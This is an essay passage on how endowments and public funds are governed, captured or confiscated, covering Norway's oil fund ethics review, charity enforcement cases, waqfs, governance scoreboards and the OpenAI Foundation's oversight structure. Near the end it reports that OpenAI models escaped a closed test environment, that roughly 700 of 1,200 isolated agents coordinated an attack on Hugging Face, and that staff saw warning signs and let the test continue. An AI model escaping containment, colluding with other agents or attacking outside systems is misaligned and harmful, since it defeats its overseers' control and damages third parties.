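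This worry is hard to separate from the one about technology shares, because the companies at risk of exclusion were American. Excluding Microsoft would have both made the fund less diversified and offended the US government.

### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. It proposed keeping both ethical obligations and the Council's professional independence, but the Council would only assess the risk that a company was involved in serious violations. Norges Bank would decide how to respond. According to NHH, the bank would generally try engagement first and exclude the company if that failed.

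Engagement can do more good than selling. If a clothing company wants to keep a large and respected shareholder, it may agree to return workers' passports and pay back their recruitment fees, whereas a new owner of the shares might never raise the subject. But engagement works best when the company can fix the problem cheaply. Persuading a company to give up an army as a customer is much harder, especially for a shareholder that typically owns a percent or two. Without a deadline, Norges Bank could also keep talking for years, and it would be the only judge of whether the talks had failed.

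The committee made an exception to the ban on nuclear weapons producers for companies based in allied countries whose nuclear weapons are recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, namely the United States, Britain and France. The fund could therefore invest in Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems again. The committee would mostly keep the climate criteria, but Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that it would let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance argued that this would weaken the climate criteria in practice.

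The proposal is more open than the interim rules but less open than the old system. The public would again learn which companies the fund had excluded and why, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to Norges Bank's board would stay secret. If the Council found that a large company was contributing to war crimes and the bank kept the shares, the public might never learn of the finding. Under the old rules, the Council's recommendations were public even when the bank chose a milder measure.

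The committee also wanted Norges Bank to plan and rehearse for conflicts that suddenly turn into wars. This addresses a weakness of the old system, in which the Council's investigations were slow because companies had a right to reply. In August 2025, the ministry had to intervene to get a quick review.

### The government's response

Stoltenberg welcomed the argument for the nuclear exception. When he received the report, he called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent, yet its pension fund could not invest in the companies that made this deterrent credible. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre was more careful, saying that the government would hold a consultation before forming an opinion and making a proposal (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The proposal will go to the Storting as a white paper. According to the trade union confederation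 LO (2026), Stoltenberg had earlier given an assurance that the new framework would rest on UN and OECD standards for business conduct from 2027.

The parties took positions without waiting for the consultation. The Greens called the nuclear exception "completely crazy", and the Socialist Left Party and the Reds also opposed it. The Liberals found it "enormously problematic". The Conservatives saw a good starting point for further work, and only the Progress Party was clearly in favour. Labour is divided. Skurdal notes that much of the trade union movement and Labour's youth wing oppose the proposals, while three large newspapers support them. The Red Cross called the nuclear exception a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026).

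### Revision or retreat

Supporters can fairly describe all this as a legitimate revision. The code recorded what the Storting, on behalf of the fund's owners, considered unacceptable, so it never belonged to the Council. The Storting had already revised it after earlier committee reports and public debate, and a code that depends on broad support has to change when opinion does. By this report's definition, the fund has been faithful to its terms, because the people entitled to change them did so openly and by a large majority.

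They also have non-financial reasons. The first ethical obligation is to future generations, and the fund now pays for about a quarter of the state budget. It has also become harder to decide what counts as "contributing". Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 fighter with more than 1,500 subcontractors, including the Norwegian company Kongsberg, so a broad reading of the word could cover a large part of Western industry.

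Critics say politicians kept to their principles only until doing so became expensive. Politicians supported the code for twenty years while it cost almost nothing, then suspended it within weeks of concluding that it might apply to companies that mattered to the fund's returns. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator whom Tollersrud quotes, said that weakening the Council invited foreign and domestic interests to put more pressure on Norway. He also thought it would damage Norway's reputation, since a country that had never been richer was saying it could no longer afford its ethics. The decision invites pressure whatever the government's real motive was, because Graham and others can reasonably conclude that threats helped.

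The critics are right about the cause, since Stoltenberg openly told the Storting that possible exclusions could worsen the fund's risk and return. But a financial cost can be a good reason to reconsider a rule, particularly if nobody foresaw that cost when making the rule. Few members of the 2021 Storting probably imagined that the wording they approved might apply to Microsoft. It would have been worse to hide the cost and quietly tell the Council to leave technology companies alone.

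The suspension is harder to defend than the review. The old rules had stayed in force while the Mestad Committee worked, and they could have stayed in force this time too. Norges Bank's board already had the final say and often chose a milder measure than exclusion. Stoltenberg's best answer is that the guidelines did not let the bank weigh wider concerns, such as the effect of a sale on the whole fund. But the Storting could have fixed this with a narrow change, for example by requiring its own approval before the fund excluded any company that made up more than 1% of the fund's value. The Council could then have continued its work on the plantations and clothing factories.

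Two former members of the Council took a similar view. Skurdal reports that Cecilie Hellestveit, who left three days after the interim rules began, and Johan H. Andresen, a former chair, called it irresponsible to set the Council aside and warned against changing a safe and proven model.

Stoltenberg is right that Norway's position on nuclear weapons looks inconsistent. The country pays BAE large sums for frigates but considers it unethical to receive much smaller sums from BAE in dividends. The ban makes little sense as a way to reduce the production of nuclear weapons, because a big order helps BAE more than a shareholder does. It is easier to defend as a decision about what Norwegians want to profit from. The state needs frigates and few companies can build them, while the fund has thousands of other companies to choose from.

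The paradox is not new, since Norway was already a member of NATO when the Graver Committee wrote its report and when a unanimous Storting extended the ban to submarines in 2021. The danger from Russia has changed since then, and public opinion may have changed with it. The Graver Committee's test is whether a value has broad and lasting support. It gives no clear answer here, because the ban no longer has such support and lifting it doesn't either.

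Stoltenberg could probably pass the committee's proposals with votes from the right. The code would then have much narrower support than in 2021, and a left-wing majority could restore the ban after the next election. Norges Bank might end up selling shares in Lockheed Martin, buying them back and selling them again as governments changed, the kind of party politics the Graver Committee had tried to keep out of the fund.

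## Who enforces a fund's purpose, and how funds are captured or confiscated

When Norway's parliament suspended the ethical code of the country's oil fund, opposition parties and newspapers argued about it in public. Most charities don't get this kind of public scrutiny. If their trustees misuse the money, often only a public official can take them to court, and that official may have thousands of other charities to watch.

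### Who can sue

Suppose one of Edith Marlow's trustees owns a nursing agency, and the trustees pay it the whole £4,000 a year to visit the town's last two tuberculosis patients. The patients don't own shares of the fund, so they can't sue as private beneficiaries could. In England, the Charities Act 2011 lets any two residents of the area bring a case about a local charity, but they need permission from the Charity Commission or a judge, and they would have to risk their own money on lawyers to recover a few thousand pounds for somebody else.

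American law is usually narrower. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, who have long experience as charity regulators, write in *Charitable Oversight* (2025) that, almost without exception, only the state attorney general can enforce a gift after the donor dies. In many states this is also true while the donor is alive. The Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for nursing scholarships, and later complained that the university had closed its nursing school and put the money into its general funds. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court refused to hear the complaint because the foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms.

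Some states have since made it easier for donors and their families to sue. In 2001 a New York appeals court let Adele Smithers sue a hospital over her late husband's $10 million gift for treating alcoholism, although the attorney general had already settled with the hospital. The Uniform Trust Code also lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. These rules help donors who are alive or have determined relatives, but a fund meant to last three centuries will outlive the donor and those relatives.

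Judges have a reasonable motive for barring donors from suing, because a charity with ten thousand donors could face ten thousand plaintiffs and spend its money on lawyers. But the rule leaves a gap in enforcement that the board cannot be relied on to fill. Shareholders lose money when a company's directors are careless, whereas Atkins and colleagues point out that a charity's board members have no financial stake in watching closely.

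### How much supervision takes place

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) provides the best count of American charity regulators, based on a survey of state offices in 2013 and 2014. It found about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 states and other jurisdictions. The country had roughly a million registered charities, or nearly 3,000 per staff member. In 31% of the jurisdictions, charity oversight took up less than one full-time job, and only 19% had ten or more posts.

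Much of this effort goes into fighting fundraising fraud. Of the offices surveyed, 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, compared with 36% for trusts. This is understandable, since people are more likely to complain about a fake veterans' charity than about a trust that has quietly drifted from its purpose. The usual response is also mild, with nearly all the offices writing letters to charities and fewer going to court.

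The staff count is old, but Atkins and colleagues report that state resources have stayed largely flat while the sector has grown. More than 300,000 new charities gained tax exemption between 2020 and 2023. The federal tax agency (IRS) examines fewer than 1% of exempt organisations a year. It also checks organisations less than it once did before granting exemption. A study of small organisations approved through a shortened form found that between 26% and 46% did not qualify.

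Most trustees are probably honest, and a few inspectors would be enough if nearly all were. But there are too few inspections to know how many are dishonest. When the Urban Institute analysed the survey further, it found that offices with more staff tended to do more. More staff would therefore probably uncover more abuse, although states that care more about charities may both hire more people and do more.

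Attorneys general have political interests too. Voters elect them in 43 states, and many go on to run for governor. A charity's trustees and neighbours can vote and donate to campaigns, but the people it serves may be too young to vote, live in another state or not be born yet. In Hawaii, an attorney general challenged a charity's powerful trustees, and in Pennsylvania, one sided with a charity's neighbours.

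### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last descendant of the king who united Hawaii, died in 1884 and left her lands to found the Kamehameha Schools. Her will asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose the trustees. The plan's weakness was that the justices might have to judge trustees they had chosen. Before statehood, when somebody challenged an appointment, the justices held that they had acted as private individuals, not as a court, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Making it all pono a work in progress* (2007). A federal appeals court agreed.

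After statehood, governors appointed the justices, and the estate became very valuable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reports that trustees' yearly pay rose from $50,000 to more than $500,000 within a couple of decades. According to ICNL's *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy*, it averaged about $900,000 per trustee by the late 1990s, which the trustees defended as within the limit set by a state formula. The five trustees included a former president of the state senate, a former speaker of the house and a close friend of the governor who had appointed the justices.

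The trustees were together paid about $4.5 million a year, less than 0.06% of an estate then worth about $8 billion, and many investment managers charge more. Making the job a political prize did more damage, because people appointed that way tend to have friends to reward. After a year's investigation, the attorney general, Margery Bronster, accused the trustees of taking kickbacks and giving improper contracts and favourable deals to friends and family. A lawyer for one of them, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hawaiian Trust Hit by Wave of Legal Woes*, said the government wanted to control the estate's assets and that non-Hawaiians were directing a "robbery of the native people".

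The complaints had started with Hawaiians. In *Renewed Trust*, Brandt, King and colleagues (1999) recall that a group of Hawaiians asked for a meeting in 1997 to discuss what certain trustees were doing. Brandt, King and three others then published a long newspaper essay, "Broken Trust", and the governor ordered Bronster's inquiry. Four of the five justices soon gave up choosing trustees. In a statement quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees of Hawaii's Wealthiest Charity Make Changes to Quell Criticism*, they said continuing would undermine trust in the judiciary.

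Bronster lost her job over the investigation in April 1999, when the state senate, where one of the trustees had once presided, refused to confirm her for another term. By then the IRS had finished an audit and threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May a judge removed four of them and accepted the fifth's resignation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit* reported. The removals were temporary, but all five trustees had left permanently by the end of the year. Courts later dismissed criminal charges against two of them.

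The IRS succeeded because its officials did not need anything from Hawaii's politicians. But its threat to revoke the tax exemption was poorly targeted, since revocation would have cost the schools a great deal of money without costing the trustees anything. The threat worked only because a judge could prevent revocation by replacing the trustees.

Since 2000 the Hawaii Probate Court has supervised the procedure for choosing trustees, which it revised in its *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025). The estate was worth about $11.9 billion in 2022, according to Kamehameha Schools' *Trustees' Petition for Review of Trustee Selection Process and Trustee Terms* (2022). The capture was reversible partly because much of the wealth was land, which could not be moved abroad.

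### 1MDB and Nauru

Rose (2019), in *The Political and Governance Risks of Sovereign Wealth*, concludes that sovereign wealth funds have generally been benign investors abroad and that the serious remaining risks are in the funds' home countries. Foreign governments once worried most about what the funds would do abroad.

1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company set up in 2009, is a notorious example of capture, although it ran mainly on borrowed money and was not strictly a sovereign wealth fund. Prime minister Najib Razak was also finance minister and chaired the company's advisory board, and its major decisions needed his approval. American prosecutors say that officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion from the company between 2009 and 2015. One method was to send money to an offshore company with nearly the same name as a real business partner, so that the payments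 looked normal in the accounts.

In July 2015 newspapers reported that nearly $700 million had reached Najib's personal bank accounts. The government replaced the attorney general that month, officially because of his health, and his successor cleared Najib, who said the money was a Saudi gift. Investigators in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore continued their inquiries. Malaysian prosecutors charged Najib only after he lost the 2018 election, and courts convicted him in 2020 over a former 1MDB subsidiary and in December 2025 over 1MDB itself. He has denied wrongdoing. As in Hawaii, the people who controlled the fund had influence over those who were supposed to police it, and much of the pressure had to come from outside.

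Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, also lost its fund. It put part of its income from mining phosphate, a fertiliser, into a trust to support the islanders once the deposits ran out. The trust held well over A$1 billion at its peak around 1990. Its managers bought hotels and office towers, and Nauru also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Some advisers were dishonest, but the government also kept spending as mining income fell, and it borrowed against the trust's property to do so. In 2004 a lender's receivers took over the main buildings, including a tower in Melbourne.

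The islanders paid no income tax, so Nauru's politicians faced the same temptation as Alberta's, with a much smaller economy to fall back on. The government's borrowing made the problem worse. A limit on withdrawals, such as Norway's or Alaska's, offers little protection if the government can pledge the fund's assets to a bank. Nauru started a new trust in 2015, and this time the foreign governments that contribute to it help supervise it.

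### Hershey and its neighbours

People who hold no office in a fund can also use it for their own ends. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left his fortune in trust for a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust still controlled the Hershey Company and had more than half of its wealth in the company's shares. Keeping so much in one company is risky, and in July the trustees announced that they would sell.

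When the trust that controlled Hershey planned to sell the company, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 because a buyer would pay extra for control (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). Residents feared that a new owner would close the factory. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to block the sale. After he won a temporary injunction, the trustees dropped the sale and the price fell to $65.

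Fisher argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts" and that the trustees therefore had to consider the town as well as the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls the argument novel and accuses Fisher and the courts of turning trust law upside down. The criticism is fair, because if every charity owes a duty to the public at large, an attorney general can demand that a charity invest for the benefit of whichever voters object.

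The town had concerns beyond money. August Memmi, a local official quoted in Florida Trend's *Business Beat*, said that losing the company would take away "the core of our community". Hershey had built the town as well as the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's article notes that Hershey considered selling the company more than once, but accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way.

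Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust owned a little under a third of the shares, so its part of the loss was about $850 million. They also conclude that society was worse off, but share prices alone can't prove this. If investors expected a buyer to cut jobs in Hershey, part of the rise in the share price would have come at the expense of local wages. The loss may not have affected the orphans either, because the school already had more than $5 billion for about 1,200 pupils.

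Even so, Fisher was supposed to protect the fund, and he argued instead for people who could vote for him in the election, which he lost. The legislature then gave the attorney general more say over any future sale. Fisher helped to bring about a form of capture, though a mild one, since no money was stolen and the school kept its purpose.

### Robertson v. Princeton

A university that receives money for one programme decides which costs belong to that programme, and outsiders find those decisions hard to check. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million to train graduate students at Princeton for public service. The gift went into a separate foundation, for which Princeton named four trustees and the family named three. In 2002 her children and other relatives sued Princeton, saying that it had used the money for other things and that too few graduates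 were going into government.

The case settled in December 2008, before trial. The foundation's assets had been above $900 million that June and were probably at least $700 million when the case settled, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*. The assets went into a restricted fund at Princeton for the same graduate programme. The foundation also had to reimburse the family for $40 million in legal costs and give $50 million to a new charity of the family's choosing that would prepare students for government service, according to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008).

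Princeton's legal bill was also about $40 million, so the two sides' lawyers cost about $80 million in total, more than twice the original gift before adjusting for inflation. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bitter End*, most of the foundation's payout would probably go to the lawyers.

No judge ruled on whether Princeton had misused the money, so capture was never proven. The case is better evidence of how much money and time enforcement takes. The Robertsons had seats on the board and tens of millions of dollars for lawyers, which almost no donor has, and they still needed six years to reach a compromise. They also lost their oversight. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) explains that spending once subject to the foundation's board is now under the university's sole control. The lawsuit may have made other universities more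 careful with restricted gifts, which would be a considerable benefit, but nobody has measured that.

### England's chantries

A government can take an endowment by passing a law, without first gaining control of its board. England did this with chantries, which were funds, usually of land, that paid a priest to say masses for the founder's soul. Many chantry priests also taught children or helped in the parish. An Act of 1545 let Henry VIII take chantries over, on the grounds that their custodians were misusing them and that he had wars to pay for, but he died before taking many. In 1547 Edward VI's government passed a second Act, on the grounds that masses for the dead rested on false beliefs about purgatory, and dissolved more than two thousand chantries and similar foundations.

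Royal commissioners had already visited the chantries and listed their income, so the Crown knew what it was taking. According to the 1545 Act, founders' heirs and others were already taking chantry land for themselves before the Crown could. The threat of confiscation can break up a fund by itself, because people who expect to lose the assets have a reason to take them first.

The 1547 Act promised that the wealth would support schools and the poor. The commissioners kept some schools going, often by replacing the land with a fixed salary for the teacher, which then lost value to inflation. The Crown sold much of the land to pay for war with Scotland.

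Good management did not protect these funds, because the government objected to their purpose. Even priests who had said every mass lost their posts. Founders who had also paid for a school did somewhat better, since the new regime still wanted schools. This is a modest argument for giving a perpetual fund more than one purpose, at least if a future government might object to the main one.

### The waqf

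The waqf, a perpetual endowment under Islamic law, lasted much longer than the chantry and did far more. A founder dedicated property, typically land or shops, to a service such as a mosque, a fountain or a school. A manager ran the endowment under a judge's supervision. In the late eighteenth century, waqf-funded soup kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day in Istanbul.

In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, the economist Timur Kuran explains the success of the waqf, or Islamic endowment, as a bargain. A ruler in the premodern Middle East could seize a rich subject's property fairly easily, but he would look impious if he took property dedicated to God. A founder who gave up ownership could therefore keep much of the income safely by naming himself manager and drawing a salary. He could also employ relatives and choose his successor. The public got services that the ruler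 did not have to provide. Kuran calls this a credible commitment, a promise that people can rely on because breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

A more recent case, from Indonesia, supports this part of the theory. When the government planned to redistribute large landholdings in the 1960s, it exempted waqf land, and landowners moved property into waqfs to protect it from the state. Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)* reports that local religious leaders gained most from the transfers, and that places with more transfers showed greater support for Islamist parties decades later.

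Kuran argues that the protection made waqfs severely inflexible. A manager had to follow the founder's instructions to the letter, and a waqf, unlike a corporation, could not rewrite its own rules. If traders stopped using the road where a founder had paid for a caravan inn, the manager could not lawfully run a school instead. Managers found ways around this, for example by persuading a judge to approve an exchange of property or a very long lease. Some of these deals helped the charity and others robbed it. Kuran thinks that so much evasion eventually made the whole system look illegitimate, so modernising governments met less resistance when they took it over. The Ottoman state put many of the great waqfs under a ministry from 1826 and kept part of their revenue.

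*Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (Kuran, 2013) adds a political cause. Founders had fixed what each waqf did, so waqfs could not form lasting coalitions, and thousands of rich institutions each faced the state alone.

Historians who work on Ottoman court records have questioned how rigid waqfs were. Miriam Hoexter, who studied Algiers, and Richard van Leeuwen, who studied Damascus, describe managers and judges regularly adapting endowments. On this view, exchanges and long leases were accepted parts of the law, and Kuran is wrong to treat them mainly as evasion. Murat Çizakça points to waqfs that held cash and lent it out, which could easily change their investments. He puts more of the blame for the decline on governments and European pressure.

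It is also hard to show that rigidity leads to seizure. England's monasteries were corporations and could manage their affairs much more freely than a waqf could, but Henry VIII wanted their land and had dissolved them all by 1540.

Kuran and his critics are partly describing the same thing. Waqfs often adapted, but a manager had to find a judge willing to approve each change, and a dishonest manager could use the same procedure as an honest one. This is a real drawback of strict terms. The claim that strict terms led to confiscation is weaker, since rulers short of money have taken both strict and flexible endowments.

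### Do governance scores predict conduct?

Researchers have tried to measure how well sovereign wealth funds are protected. The economist Edwin Truman built the best-known scoreboard, which gives a fund up to one point on each of 33 questions about its structure, governance, publications and risk management. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability Explored*, Truman (2017) describes the 2015 edition, in which sixty funds averaged 62%. Norway scored highest with 98% and Equatorial Guinea lowest with 11%. Funds earned 89% of the available points for having regular audits, but only 58% for publishing them and 28% for naming the outside managers who invest their money.

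*Sovereign wealth funds are growing more slowly, and governance issues remain* (Maire, Mazarei and Truman) contains the fifth and latest edition of the scoreboard, which uses data from 2019. The main annual scoreboard now comes from Global SWF, a research and consulting firm. It asks 25 yes-or-no questions about 200 sovereign and public pension funds, ten on governance, ten on sustainability and five on resilience. In July 2026 the average score was 60%, and nine funds had perfect scores, according to Global SWF (2026). One was Norway's, although the Storting had suspended the fund's ethical exclusions eight months earlier. Under the criteria in Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025), a fund gets a point for either excluding companies or engaging with them, which helps explain the score.

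The two scoreboards can disagree sharply about the same fund.

| Fund | Truman, 2015 | Global SWF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 94% | 100% |
| Timor-Leste | 88% | 48% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 81% | 44% |
| Nigeria | 76% | 100% |
| Angola | 67% | 64% |
| Botswana | 59% | 28% |
| Libya | 23% | 84% |

The figures are ten years apart, and some funds did change in that time. But a fund with good financial controls and no sustainability staff will score much lower on Global SWF's scoreboard than on the other. Both scoreboards also rely on what funds publish about themselves. Global SWF sends each fund its draft score and allows five weeks for comments, and 57 funds have raised their scores by contesting their drafts. It says it treats all funds equally, though 45 of the 200 have been its customers.

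Angola's fund gives the strongest reason to doubt these scores. The president's son chaired the $5 billion Fundo Soberano de Angola, which announced in 2017 that it had kept a score of 8 out of 10 on another transparency index. That November the BBC's *Paradise Papers* report used leaked documents to show that Jean-Claude Bastos, a friend of the chairman, managed about 85% of the fund. His company had received more than $90 million in fees over 20 months and paid him $41 million of that in dividends. The fees came to about 1.1% of the fund's original value a year, nearly twenty times the share that Hawaii's trustees took. Bastos also had personal stakes in projects that the fund paid for on his advice.

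Everyone involved denied wrongdoing, and Bastos said the fees were normal for the industry. The fund later regained control of $3.35 billion of assets, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Bastos, according to Bloomberg's *Angola Says It Recovers $3.35 Billion of Assets From Quantum*. The fund had published annual reports throughout, but the public learned about the conflicts of interest from a leak. Konfidants' *African Sovereign Wealth Funds Index 2018* (2018) concluded that the allegations cast doubt on the audits and disclosures behind the fund's good reputation.

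One case can't show that scores are useless. Truman found that funds which publish more have clearer lines of authority, and inferred that they are likely to be more accountable in practice. But he took both measures from the same published documents and did not check how any fund behaved. Global SWF reports a correlation of 0.54 between countries' scores and their ratings for perceived corruption, and 0.38 between funds' scores and their returns. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores can account for about 29% of the variation in corruption ratings and 14% of the variation in returns. But the corruption ratings describe whole governments, and high returns don't show that a fund was faithful to its purpose.

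A high score is therefore best read as a sign that outsiders have something to check. Testing whether it predicts honesty would mean taking the scores from one year and counting the thefts, raids and closures over the next ten, including at funds that had disappeared. The scoreboards make this harder by dropping funds that the test would need. Truman removed Venezuela's and Kazakhstan's funds from the 2015 edition because they seemed to be emptying fast and published little.

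### Failures without a denominator

The Bishop Estate and 1MDB, like the stories of funds that drifted from their purpose, don't show how common such losses are. Two scandals would be alarming among fifty funds but not among fifty thousand. Looking only at funds that survived, such as Franklin's two, makes losses seem rarer than they are. Oxford's medieval colleges still have their endowments, but the chantries founded in the same years no longer exist.

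Court archives sometimes record the funds that failed as well as those that survived, which almost no other evidence on the subject does. Çizakça followed the cash waqfs of the Ottoman city of Bursa through registers from 1555 to 1823 and found that only about a fifth lasted more than a century. If the risk of loss was constant, it was about 1.6% a year. Some of the waqfs that vanished from the registers may have merged with others, and small loan funds in one city are a poor guide to a modern state's savings.

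## Wealth from AI companies held for a public mission

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times article on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

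Nearly all of this wealth is OpenAI shares or rights to them. The foundation has to give money away and also oversee the company that money comes from, so strict oversight could make the foundation poorer.

### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, at most 100 times for the earliest investors, and everything above these caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit then did very little. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and that it gave only $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

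In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate grant-maker. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, notes that this gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

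The restructuring took effect that October. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the foundation received shares then worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company's valuation reached a milestone. Its stake was about 26%. In return, it gave up its claim to the profits above the caps.

Suppose the caps had limited all the investors together to $1 trillion. The nonprofit's share would then have depended on the company's eventual value like this:

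| Company's eventual value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real caps were more complicated, and new share issues will shrink the 26%. But the example shows that the nonprofit accepted terms that leave it better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and much worse off if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company before it, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

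Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. His argument is good because a claim on distant profits cannot pay for research today. Even Not For Private Gain (2026), which calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, accepts that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

By September 2026 the coalition valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. In March OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion at that valuation.

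### What the attorneys general secured

The two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but they agreed not to object in exchange for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them in detail.

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company has the same mission as the foundation and needs the foundation's written approval to change that mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

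On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Suppose staff suspect that a new model could help hackers, and delaying its release by six weeks would cost $500 million. OpenAI's directors may not weigh that loss against the danger, as directors of an ordinary company could. The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

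*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, criticizes OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but it probably matters less in law than the separate rule on safety decisions, which does not depend on how OpenAI words its mission.

The agreement has weaker points. The company's own board decides which of its directors are independent. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which the foundation's board may give up. The foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, but it doesn't need his permission. If he objected, he would have to go to court within those 21 days or try to undo the change later.

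Few charities have been supervised as closely as the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the state's attorney general can hire experts to review major changes at the foundation's expense. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She is elected only by Delaware's voters, about a million people.

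### The power to stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

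The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the arrangement works, though the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

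Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

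Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Its authority covers development as well as release, so it includes tests like this one. But staff can bring a release to the committee as a single decision, while they make choices about testing every day. Part-time directors will usually learn of those choices only if an employee thinks to tell them.

OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. It also paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could move the work to more secure systems. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, which will show whether he is willing to enforce the 2025 agreement.

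### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave the foundation until late October to add a second director who served only the foundation. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop an important training method at OpenAI before leaving in 2021.

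*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, and in number it is. But a board that wanted a quiet second member would probably not have picked Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at about 15% over three years. He joined the safety committee and asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Still, the nine directors who serve on both boards can outvote him and Kolter.

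Several of those nine have other business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to the company or its market, out of the ten who served before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties give the directors personal reasons to want the company to grow quickly, though they do not prove that anybody made a bad decision.

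Replacing all nine would not remove the conflict completely, because the foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. If a delay reduced the company's value by 2%, the foundation would lose about $4 billion, several times what it plans to give away in a year. The mission-only rule formally addresses this, since the foundation is a stockholder and directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests. But the foundation's directors will still know that a delay could cost its medical research programme money.

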